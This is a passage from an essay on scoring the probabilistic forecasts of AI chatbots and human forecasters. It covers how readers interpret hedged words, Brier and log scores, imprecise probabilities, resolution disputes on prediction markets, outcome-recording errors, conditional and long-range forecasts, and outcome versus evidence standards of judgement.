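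The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, missed by 28 points, more than the 25 it would have missed by if it had always answered 50. A word list therefore seems tolerable for interpreting the better models but poor for the weakest ones. The test used isolated words and a single style of prompt, and it didn't include the newest models of late 2026.

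Choosing a word for a known probability seems harder than interpreting one. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine mostly small models samples from a simulated forecast and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher probabilities. Giving the models the most likely value directly didn't fix this. (The study's calibration score also penalises a model for never using some of the phrases, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model put them in the wrong order.)

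Other studies compare hedges with the truth. Tao and colleagues asked models short factual questions, converted the hedges in the answers to probabilities, and checked whether the answers were correct. When Claude Sonnet 4 got only the question, its hedges had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUC of 0.62. Adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain improved these to 0.20 and 0.82. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5, whose AUC went from 0.50 to 0.53. So bad hedging can come from the prompt rather than from a lack of self-knowledge, though not in every model. Similarly, Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as a citizen addressing a monarch or a suspect facing an interrogator, and found that the models' choice of hedges and their calibration varied greatly between roles.

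Terranova and colleagues found that hedges were poorly calibrated in small and medium-sized open models too, with an ECE of 0.49 in free-form answers. But on multiple-choice questions, the percentages these models stated were even worse calibrated than their hedges. This result doesn't justify dropping numbers from AI forecasts, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and were answering quiz questions, whereas the systems that now match professional forecasters state probabilities. None of these studies scored hedged statements about the future, so there is little evidence on how well the hedges in chatbots' forecasts match outcomes.

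### What vagueness costs

Suppose different readers take a hedge to mean different probabilities. Call a reader's probability P, the average over readers m, and the outcome y (1 or 0). Each reader's Brier score is (P − y)². Since P − y = (P − m) + (m − y), squaring gives

(P − m)² + 2(P − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

The middle term averages to zero over readers, because P − m does. The first term averages to the variance of the readings. So

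average Brier score = (m − y)² + variance.

If readers' interpretations of "likely" are spread evenly from 60% to 90%, their mean is 75% and their variance is the width squared divided by 12, or 0.3²/12 = 0.0075. If the event happens, the average Brier score is 0.0625 + 0.0075 = 0.07. If it doesn't, the average is 0.5625 + 0.0075 = 0.57. A forecaster who said "75%" would have scored 0.0075 better in both cases. Stating a probability about 9 points from the true one worsens the score by the same amount on average, so the penalty for an ordinary hedge is small but not negligible.

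The logarithmic score also penalizes vagueness, but the penalty depends on the outcome. For the same spread, it is about 0.007 after a Yes and 0.068 after a No, mainly because readers who took the forecast to mean 90% score so badly when the event doesn't happen.

Whether a grader should penalize the spread in interpretations of a hedged word depends on where the spread comes from. If thousands of people read the answer and each acts on a different number, the average Brier score measures how well the answer served them, and the variance adds to their average error. A single reader who is unsure what "likely" meant can act on the average, 75%, and the fair score is then that of a 75% forecast. A chatbot with many users seems closer to the first case.

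Yeh and colleagues object that the average Brier score improves when readers agree about a hedge, even if the hedge misleads them. Their data include two groups of correct answers with weak hedges, which readers took to mean about 45% and 43% on average. Readers agreed more about the first group, which got the better average Brier score, 0.35 against 0.44. Yeh and colleagues think the first group should score worse, because its answers conveyed unjustified doubt to nearly everyone. Their alternative, Faithfulness Divergence, measures how far one observation of the truth would shift the fitted beta distribution, then multiplies the result by how strongly readers agree.

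That multiplication makes the measure risky to use as a training target. For a hedge that readers take to mean 80% on average, about something that doesn't happen, the penalty is about 1.9 if readers agree closely (beta parameters summing to 25), 0.9 if they disagree widely (summing to 1), and only 0.15 if nearly all of them hear either "no" or "yes" (summing to 0.1). As disagreement grows, the penalty approaches zero whatever the outcome, so a system could get an excellent score by using hedges that readers can't agree on. The Brier score's extra penalty for vague wording creates a better incentive, since a system can always avoid it by stating a number.

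### Whose reading counts

The calculation above scores a statement as readers understood it, and a developer might object that the system meant something else. Evans and colleagues mostly favor the listener's interpretation, because a truthfulness standard is meant to prevent people from being deceived. They propose scoring the statement under each interpretation, weighting each score by how likely listeners are to adopt that interpretation, and adding up the results. In a footnote, they suggest defining each weight as the probability listeners would assign to the system saying, if asked to clarify, that it had intended that interpretation.

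Suppose a chatbot says that "inflation will probably fall next year", and the rate then drops from 4% to 3%. Suppose also that 70% of listeners took the statement to mean that prices would rise more slowly, which happened, and 30% took it to mean that prices would fall, which didn't. If "probably" means 75%, weighting the Brier score for each interpretation by its share of listeners gives 0.7 × 0.0625 + 0.3 × 0.5625 = 0.21. If everyone had understood the statement correctly, the score would have been 0.06. When listeners differ on what probability "probably" means, weighting the scores in the same way gives the average score over listeners, which includes a penalty for the variance in their interpretations.

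It is reasonable to penalize a system for its listeners' confusion about inflation, because a few more words could have prevented it, and the listeners might not have known they needed to ask what the forecast meant. Grading by intended meaning would also invite abuse. A developer could claim that "unlikely" was meant to cover everything below 50%, and nobody outside the company could prove otherwise.

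The system's intended meaning does matter to a researcher measuring its knowledge. A model that always uses "likely" to mean 90% may be an excellent forecaster with unusual wording, and anyone with a record of its forecasts could convert the word to a probability. The researcher should get the model's number when it makes the forecast, because a number given after the outcome isn't reliable evidence of what the model meant.

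Eikema and colleagues focus more on the speaker, testing whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. They split an answer into claims, estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how rarely its other sampled answers contradict that claim, and compare this estimate with how confident the wording sounds. On a scale where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, one open model scored 0.52 on a set of factual questions, and 0.78 after they trained it to hedge. The measure still needs a table of what people take the words to mean. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, and always says "certain", would also get a perfect score.

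Any grade that users will see should reflect how the people who receive the answer understand its hedged words. A grader might therefore need different weights for a chatbot used by meteorologists and one used by the public.

### Unsure about the probability

"There is a 72% chance of rain" and "I think it will rain, but check a proper forecast" express different kinds of uncertainty. Evans and colleagues call the first claim probabilistic and the second unconfident. An unconfident claim discourages the listener from relying on it and encourages them to look for other evidence. A probabilistic claim can still be confident. In their example, a system says it has considered all the relevant evidence and God is "exactly 72% likely to exist". The system is uncertain whether God exists but confident in the 72%, and it implies that there is little point in looking elsewhere.

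A bot's probabilities and its confidence in them can vary independently. It might give 50% for a coin toss with complete confidence and 50% for an election in a country it has barely read about. The Brier score treats these forecasts identically. A grader could test the bot's stated confidence by giving it more evidence and seeing how far its forecasts move. If the forecasts it called tentative move no more than the others, users learned nothing from its stated confidence.

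The distinction also affects who gets blamed for a bad forecast. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators judge a confident probability to be a negligent falsehood if it was clearly too high or too low. A negligent falsehood is a statement that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Lower confidence always makes a verdict of negligence less likely. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

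Systems could respond by filling every answer with caveats, which Evans and colleagues compare to the long terms of service that almost nobody reads. They expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to prefer systems without them, and they add that a caveat is more informative when it is rare. They appear to be right about users' preferences, and commercial pressure may well lead systems to use too few caveats rather than too many. In a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, which Ulmer and colleagues describe, ChatGPT misidentified the sources of news excerpts 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers.

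A grader can't rely on users' irritation to discourage needless hedging, because a system that developers train with a penalty for falsehoods will learn from the penalty. Scoring the hedge as a probability provides some protection. A caveat that lowers readers' probability from 90% to 60% raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.16 when the claim is true, so a system scores worse if it adds the caveat to everything it knows. If readers give the same probability with and without a stock phrase such as "nobody can predict the future", the grader should ignore the phrase, so that it can't excuse a wrong forecast. The grader can't score "I don't know" this way, because it makes no claim.

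### Hard cases

The table shows how several phrases would score under assumed readings. The spreads are invented for illustration, though the one for "possible" is modeled on the split that Mosteller and Youtz found.

| Wording | Assumed readings | Mean | Variance | Brier if Yes | Brier if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "75%" | exactly 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| "likely" | evenly from 60% to 90% | 75% | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
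| "possible" | half 5%, half 50% | 27.5% | 0.051 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| "could happen" | evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.083 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "I would not rule it out" | evenly from 5% to 25% | 15% | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Taken literally, "could happen" means only that the probability is above zero, so no outcome can contradict it. Kent labelled everything between certainty and impossibility on his scale "the general area of possibility". If readers' interpretations are spread evenly over the whole scale, the phrase scores 0.33 whether or not the event happens, worse than the 0.25 for saying "50%". In practice, context will often suggest a narrower range. "The bridge could collapse" sounds like a warning, and an engineer who said it about a bridge with a one in a billion chance of collapsing would have misled people. If a grader can't find out how readers understood the phrase, the honest course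 is to leave the claim unscored and report how many such claims the system made. Dropping these claims without reporting them would reward a system for saying "could" whenever it was unsure.

"I would not rule it out" is also literally compatible with 99%, but hardly anyone would use it for a probability that high. It usually suggests a small chance that deserves attention. Someone who used the phrase may want credit if the event happens, but with a mean reading of 15%, the forecast gets a poor score of 0.73. It still beats a rival's forecast of 1%, which scored 0.98, and that seems about right.

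It can also be unclear how far a hedge extends. Suppose a chatbot says, "The central bank will probably cut rates in March, and mortgages will get cheaper", and neither happens. If "probably" covers both claims, the second was a 75% forecast and scores 0.56. If it covers only the first, the second might count as 95% and score 0.90. The second claim could also mean that mortgages will get cheaper if the bank cuts rates, in which case it gets no score because the bank didn't cut them. This conditional reading seems the most natural here, but software that splits answers into separate sentences would probably produce the unhedged reading, which is the harshest. Each claim should therefore keep any condition or hedge that readers would carry over to it.

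### Ranges of probabilities

A chatbot can also answer with a range of probabilities, such as "60 to 80%". The interval score used for forecasts of petrol prices or launch dates can't grade this range, because it needs a true value to compare with the range. The outcome here is only Yes or No, so nobody ever observes the true probability.

Philosophers and statisticians call a forecast given as a range an imprecise probability. It may be the honest answer if the evidence doesn't support any single number. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011, better known in its 2012 journal version), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts. A rule that makes honesty the unique best policy for people with a precise probability can't do the same for people with a range.

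The Brier score can't be extended to ranges in a way that always rewards honest reporting. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 after a Yes and 0.49 after a No. Any rule for ranges must also assign "60 to 80%" a penalty for each outcome. If those penalties are 0.10 and 0.50, "70%" does better whatever happens, so nobody who cares about the score would report the range. If they are 0.08 and 0.48, the range does better whatever happens, so a forecaster who believes exactly 70% would score better by dishonestly reporting the range. If they are 0.09 and 0.49, the two reports always tie, and the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the honest one. Other pairs of penalties cause the same problem with a different precise forecast. For example, a range with penalties of 0.10 and 0.48 does worse than "68.4%", which receives 0.10 and 0.47.

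Treating the range as an even spread of readings is an example of the first problem. The spread has a variance of 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033, so "60 to 80%" always scores slightly worse than "70%".

Other researchers have proved similar impossibility theorems for strictly proper scores. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites several of them and attributes the difficulty to the forecaster's lack of knowledge.

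The proposed replies involve dropping different assumptions. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, discuss the philosopher James Joyce, who held that beliefs should aim at accuracy and can be imprecise. Joyce would drop the requirement that accuracy be a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead allow ties, dropping the requirement that an honest report score strictly better than every other. Seidenfeld and colleagues proposed a two-part score, in which the second part matters only if the first is tied. Any of these may suit a theory of rational belief, but they help a grader less, because a leaderboard needs one number per forecast and has to give forecasters a reason not to misreport.

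In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary Brier score and ask which single forecasts the forecaster would accept under it. The answer depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. Someone who accepts any forecast that is best for at least one probability in the range will accept exactly the numbers in the range, so their answers reveal the whole range. Someone who wants to limit the worst expected score will accept only one number, which for "60 to 80%" is 60%. Its worst expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 70%. A grader who demands a single number from a cautious system may get the end of the range nearest 50% and mistake caution for a lack of knowledge.

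This method can reveal a range but doesn't grade it. For most purposes, a grader should ask for a single probability to score and treat the range as a statement about confidence. The grader can then partly test the range by giving the system more evidence and seeing where its new probability falls. If a system's "60 to 80%" forecasts regularly move to 40% or 95% after an hour of further reading, the ranges were too narrow. The test works only if the system has no advance notice of it, because a system could pass by leaving its probability unchanged.

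## Deciding what happened

To score a forecast, someone has to record what happened. Suppose one bot gave an event 90% and another gave it 80%. If the event happened but the grader records No, the first bot's score against the second on Metaculus's head-to-head scale is 81 points lower than it should be. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was 0.26 points per question, which takes about 300 questions to add up to that much.

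### Criteria, sources and disputes

Whoever writes a question normally states in advance what would count as Yes and which source will settle it. After the deadline, someone compares the source with the criteria. At Kalshi, a US prediction market, an internal team does this and a committee handles unclear cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, in which someone puts down a deposit and proposes an outcome. The outcome stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. About 1.5% of proposals are challenged, and holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote on the answer, which takes another two to four days.

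Forecasting questions are settled some time after the event, so a bot that answers in between can look up what happened. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's criteria. Graders of AI forecasts should do something similar.

In 2025, traders exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. Zelenskyy wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called this a suit, and others said it wasn't one without a tie or a matching set. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how people proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's token holders settled on No. Angry traders blamed subjective judgement and concentrated voting power, while a founder of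 UMA denied that anyone had manipulated the result.

Everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn, but people disagreed about whether it was a "suit". A bot that had predicted the exact outfit would still have had to guess how the voters would classify it. A forecast of 80% would have had a Brier score of 0.04 if the outfit counted as a suit and 0.64 if it didn't. Scoring a bot this way may be fair if it trades for money, because its job is to predict the settlement. A researcher who wants to measure knowledge of the world would do better to drop the question.

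Similar disputes continued in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that a market on a peace deal stalled in June because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace. Haberler (2026), in *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*, reports that two investors sued Polymarket in July over a market about bitcoin sales by the company Strategy. The market had settled as No, but the investors say Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, covers a legal claim that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

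Careful wording helps, but disputes are hard to predict from a question's wording alone. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the models may just have been bad at spotting ambiguity.

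Official figures can be revised. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A grader who looks up such a figure years later may grade the forecast differently from one who checked at the time. Questions about statistics should therefore specify the source and which release counts, such as the first published figure.

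### How often the record is wrong

Checking outcomes by hand is slow, so graders increasingly use AI to do it. In 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used the AI search service Perplexity to resolve 2,621 questions based on news articles (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). From their tests, they estimated an error rate between 1% and 5%.

The best 2026 figure is similar, though its questions were probably harder. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had three AI agents research each of 1,499 questions and brought in a fourth, using a different model, for the 131 on which the three disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand and found four errors in the automated answers. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with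 an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Two of the four errors reversed the outcome, one in each direction. In the other two, the agents should have annulled the question because the data were unavailable. On their own, the three main agents would not have annulled any questions.

The agents had particular trouble confirming that something had not happened. If nobody reports a US attack on Greenland, there was no attack. But one question was whether a US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list, and finding no news of this proves very little. Someone has to check the list itself, and many AI agents still struggle with databases that require filling in a form.

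Weaker systems do much worse. Kota gave three models, including the small GPT-5 Nano, the results of a single web search on each of 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best way of combining their votes matched Kalshi's answer 83.4% of the time. Letting the models debate reduced this to about 76%, because confidently wrong models persuaded others to change correct answers. But on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, so a grader could accept those answers and send the rest to a person.

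Human answers aren't perfect either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports 98.2% accuracy for the answers people propose to UMA and 89.3% for GPT-4o on Polymarket questions. For any large set of questions, a grader should probably assume that one or two in a hundred recorded outcomes are wrong, and more if nobody has checked a sample.

### What wrong outcomes do to the best forecast

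Suppose an event has a true probability p, and the grader records a share e of outcomes the wrong way round. The record will show Yes if the event happens and the grader gets it right, or if it doesn't happen and the grader gets it wrong:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the forecaster reports the probability of the outcome the grader will record. If an event has probability p, and the grader records the wrong outcome with probability e whether or not the event happens, the best report is p + e(1 − 2p) rather than p.

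When e is 2%, the best report is still 50% if the true probability is 50%, and 69.2% if the true probability is 70%. If the true probability is 0.1%, the best report is about 2.1%, or 21 times the true probability.

If 1,000 events each have a 0.1% chance, one will happen on average, but the grader will also record about 20 false Yeses among the other 999. An honest forecaster who says 0.1% each time will seem to have underestimated the risk by a factor of 21. A forecaster who exaggerates tenfold, saying 1% each time, will get a lower average logarithmic penalty, 0.106 against the honest forecaster's 0.146. With correct records, the honest forecaster would have had the lower penalty, 0.008 against 0.015. The exaggerator also gets a better Brier score from the faulty records, but only by about 0.0003 per question.

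The logarithmic score's sensitivity to small probabilities, its great advantage for rare disasters, therefore helps little unless outcomes are recorded very accurately. Forecasters can protect themselves against recording errors by keeping their forecasts away from 0% and 100%. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best limits are about 3.8% and 96.2%. Such errors may partly explain why most winning Metaculus bots cap their forecasts.

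A grader who knows e can make honest reporting optimal again by converting each reported p to p + e(1 − 2p) before scoring it. But e is rarely known precisely. The two reversed outcomes that Bosse and colleagues found in 100 questions are compatible with any error rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The error rate also varies by subject. Kota's models were right more than 92% of the time on sports and finance but less than 67% of the time on cryptocurrency and companies.

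For rare events, it is better to check every recorded Yes by hand. The example has only about 21. Manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question in the study by Bosse and colleagues, so checking them all would take under five hours and remove nearly all the damage. False Noes matter much less because there are so few real events to miss.

### Grading before the deadline

Questions such as "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time, but most can't resolve No until the deadline. A grader who scores only the questions that have already resolved will therefore see almost nothing but Yeses.

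Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a 40% chance of Yes spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030. By the end of 2026, about eight of the events will have happened. On those eight, a bot that correctly said 40% for every question has a Brier score of 0.36, and a bot that said 95% for every question has a score of 0.0025. By the end of 2030, when all 100 questions have resolved, the first bot will have a score of 0.24 and the second 0.54.

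Treating the open questions as No for the time being creates the opposite bias. At the end of 2026, the honest bot would score 0.18, and a bot that gave 5% for every question would score 0.07. The bias also reverses for questions about whether something will last, such as whether a government will survive until 2030, because those can resolve early only as No.

This mistake has affected published tests. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one well-known set of past questions and at least 10% of another had resolved before their deadlines. A forecaster that knows it is being tested on past events can also infer the answer from such questions. The simplest remedy is to select questions by deadline, including only those whose answer would be known by now whether it was yes or no. If that means waiting too long, the grader can ask for a probability for each year. In the example,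 an honest bot would have given 8% for the end of 2026, and the grader can score that forecast on all 100 questions in January 2027.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

The question "If the Democrats win the next election, will the stock market crash?" has an outcome only if the Democrats win. If they lose, the question is void. Alexander explains that prediction markets then have to refund everyone's money, which is one reason they offer few such questions.

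Leaving void questions unscored keeps the Brier score proper. Let c be the chance that the condition comes true, q the chance of a crash if it does, and r the reported probability. The expected penalty is

c × [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)],

which is lowest when r = q, whatever the value of c. But a small c weakens the incentive and delays the evidence. If a condition has a 1% chance, a grader needs about a hundred such questions to get one usable score.

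The argument fails if the forecast affects the condition. Suppose a bot tells a drug company that a new medicine has a 90% chance of causing serious harm if the company releases it. The company will probably cancel the release, so nobody will score the forecast. A forecast that the medicine is safe is much more likely to be graded. Similarly, a company that asks a bot to forecast the results of two alternative plans can grade only the forecast for the plan it chooses.

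AI systems seem to do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago and found a significant gap. In November 2026, experts there still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new benchmark.

A user may not be able to tell from a correct conditional forecast whether a decision is good. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. The forecast "if the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" would deserve a good score even if the Democrats did nothing to cause the bad economy. To grade the claim that their win caused it, someone would need to know how the economy would have done if they had lost.

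The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to see how often each result follows. Real politics is much harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could still show whether a system confuses the two kinds of question.

### When the outcome comes late or never

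A developer who wants to know this month whether a system forecasts events in 2040 well has to use a substitute for the outcome. One option is to compare its forecasts with other models' forecasts, as Hege and Kutyniok (2026) do in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*. They average the other models' forecasts on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). They then extremize the average (move it further from 50%) and score each forecast against the result.

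Suppose three other models give forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90%. Their log-odds average 1.48, which corresponds to 81%. Multiplying this average by 1.5 (a factor chosen for illustration) extremizes it to 2.22, or 90%. Extremizing makes sense because each model has only part of the available information, so its forecast tends to be too close to 50%. If the score is the squared difference from the extremized 90%, a forecast of 75% gets a penalty of about 0.02.

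Hege and Kutyniok found that these proxy scores correlate strongly with Brier scores from real outcomes. The proxy scores predicted a model's future performance almost as well as past Brier scores did, and they varied much less over time. The lower variation is unsurprising, since a 70% event resolves to 0 or 1 while the consensus stays near 70%. The method of averaging mattered a great deal, and simple means and medians could perform poorly.

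Proxy scores can mislead when the models share a mistake. If every other model had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, as leading forecasters did, a model that gave 40% would have received a bad proxy score even though its forecast was better. Proxy scoring also can't identify a system that is much better informed than the rest, and a system can get an excellent score by predicting the others' forecasts.

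The other approach is to check whether a system's forecasts contradict one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use ten logical rules, one of which is that the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Another rule covers conditional forecasts. If a bot says the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and that a crash has a 20% chance of happening if they win, it must give a 10% chance to both happening.

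They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making from it. If a forecaster gives a to an event and b to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, this comes to about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time of the tests, failed it on more than half of the pairs.

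The table shows how closely this measure tracked Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more a system contradicted itself, the worse its Brier score was, in exact proportion.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
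| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check looks useful and did fairly well on both sets. The overall results are much less certain because there were only 12 to 14 forecasters, many of them versions of the same few models. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 could easily be luck. Part of the relationship also exists because stronger models are generally better across tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

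Consistency is also easy to fake, since a bot that says 50% to every question passes the first two checks in the table. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the model became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so graders can eventually test whether consistency predicted accuracy over a longer period.

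Until then, if a set of long-range forecasts is very inconsistent, that is a good reason to distrust it, since contradictory probabilities can't all be right. Consistency should increase trust only slightly. Neither consistency nor agreement with other models is strong enough evidence to hold anyone responsible for a single forecast.

### When to reopen a grade

A grader should correct a score if later evidence shows that the recorded outcome was wrong under the question's own criteria. If a court or an official filing establishes that Strategy made a sale that met the terms of the Polymarket question, researchers using that question should change No to Yes and rescore every forecaster. Polymarket may have good reasons not to take back money it has already paid out, but a leaderboard's records are easy to correct.

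Revised data need more care. Suppose someone asked in early 2000 whether Enron would report a profit above a certain amount for the year, and it did. Enron's later restatement of its earnings doesn't change what it originally reported, so the Yes should stand. If the question was what Enron would actually earn, the grader should reopen the resolution. If the wording fits both readings equally well, annulling the question is fairer than picking one after the fact.

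Evidence that the forecaster reasoned badly or got lucky may affect what we think of the forecaster, but it is no reason to change the recorded outcome.

The choice of which outcomes to recheck can also introduce bias. Developers will naturally contest results that hurt their system, but not those that happened to help it. If the grader investigates only those complaints, the corrected record will favour whoever complains most. The grader can avoid this by rechecking a random sample, like the 100 questions in the study by Bosse and colleagues, or by following a fixed rule, such as checking every Yes on a rare event. The grader should keep the old scores alongside the new ones so anyone can see which results changed and why.

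## Judging by the evidence of the time or by the outcome

People who agree on what happened can still disagree about how much it should count against a forecaster. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that in September 2026 AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Alexander, leading forecasters had given this kind of success a 5% chance for 2026.

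Under the outcome standard, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible, because the event happened. Under the evidence standard, a grader compares the 5% with the probability that the forecasters' evidence supported. If that probability was 6%, the forecast was very good despite the proof in September.

The evidence standard judges forecasters only on the evidence they had, so it doesn't penalize them for reading almost nothing. A diligence standard corrects this by also counting what they should have found out. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 5%, which their notes supported, but a few hours of searching would have turned up enough evidence to support 20%. The forecast was exactly right under the evidence standard but 15 points too low under the diligence standard.

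### Why the outcome might not matter

The argument for the evidence standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters can use only what they know, or can find out, before the information cut-off.
2. A grade for someone's judgement should depend only on how well they used what they could have used.
3. If the grader already knows what evidence the forecaster had, the outcome reveals nothing more about how well they used it.
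4. So the outcome should not affect the grade.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, make a similar argument about decisions in general. Information that arrives after a decision could not have informed it or any advice given beforehand.

People tend to accept this argument but still judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no and one was unsure.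 Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

A reader of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the case described, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, their ratings still depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

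The bias can even lead people to favour the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards, and that a red card would win $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and switched to the half-red deck for the second draw. Switching is a mistake after a red card, which suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of red, but it is sensible after a black one. The classmate who lost therefore chose better than the one who won. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

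These were small experiments, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first one with 692 participants, found that how a decision turned out affected how people rated its quality.

Baron and Hershey told their participants the probabilities, but a grader of forecasts has to estimate what probability the evidence supported. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed to people who didn't know. A grader who estimates in October what the June evidence supported will probably give too high a probability to anything that happened in September. The grader may think they are applying the evidence standard when they are partly applying the outcome standard. It helps to have people judge the evidence before the outcome is known, or to use judges who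 haven't heard the outcome.

Hindsight is a reason to apply the evidence standard carefully, but the argument's third premise has a more basic weakness, which is that a grader seldom knows exactly what evidence a forecaster had. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are then a fair clue to how good a decision was, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead those judging it. A company defending its forecasting bot has that motive. If outcomes never count, the company can also excuse every miss by claiming that the evidence pointed the other way.

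The evidence available at the time may not support any single number. Two careful people can read the same articles and estimate 5% and 20%, and a grader may have no good way to choose between them. In such cases the grader can use the evidence to rule out 0.1% or 90%, but not to rank the forecasts in between.

### Why the outcome might be enough

A defender of the outcome standard can reply that nobody needs to judge the evidence. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. Over many questions, luck mostly averages out, and a forecaster who does this outscores others with the same evidence.

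The outcome standard also rewards diligence without requiring the grader to decide how much diligence is reasonable. Suppose incumbents win half of a large set of local elections. A bot that reads nothing and always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Another bot finds local polls that support forecasts of 80% in half of the races and 20% in the others, and it averages 0.16, even if the grader doesn't know the polls exist.

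A grader who judges by the outcome also doesn't need to be as good at forecasting as the forecaster, because anyone can check whether the event happened. Evans and colleagues want the people who evaluate AI statements to understand every important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. That was easy to arrange when they wrote in 2021, but it is much harder now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. An evaluator who disagrees with a system's 30% forecast may be the worse forecaster.

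These are strong arguments, and for ranking systems on hundreds of questions they seem to me decisive.

 They depend on having many questions, though, and the required number is larger than most people would guess.

### How many questions it takes

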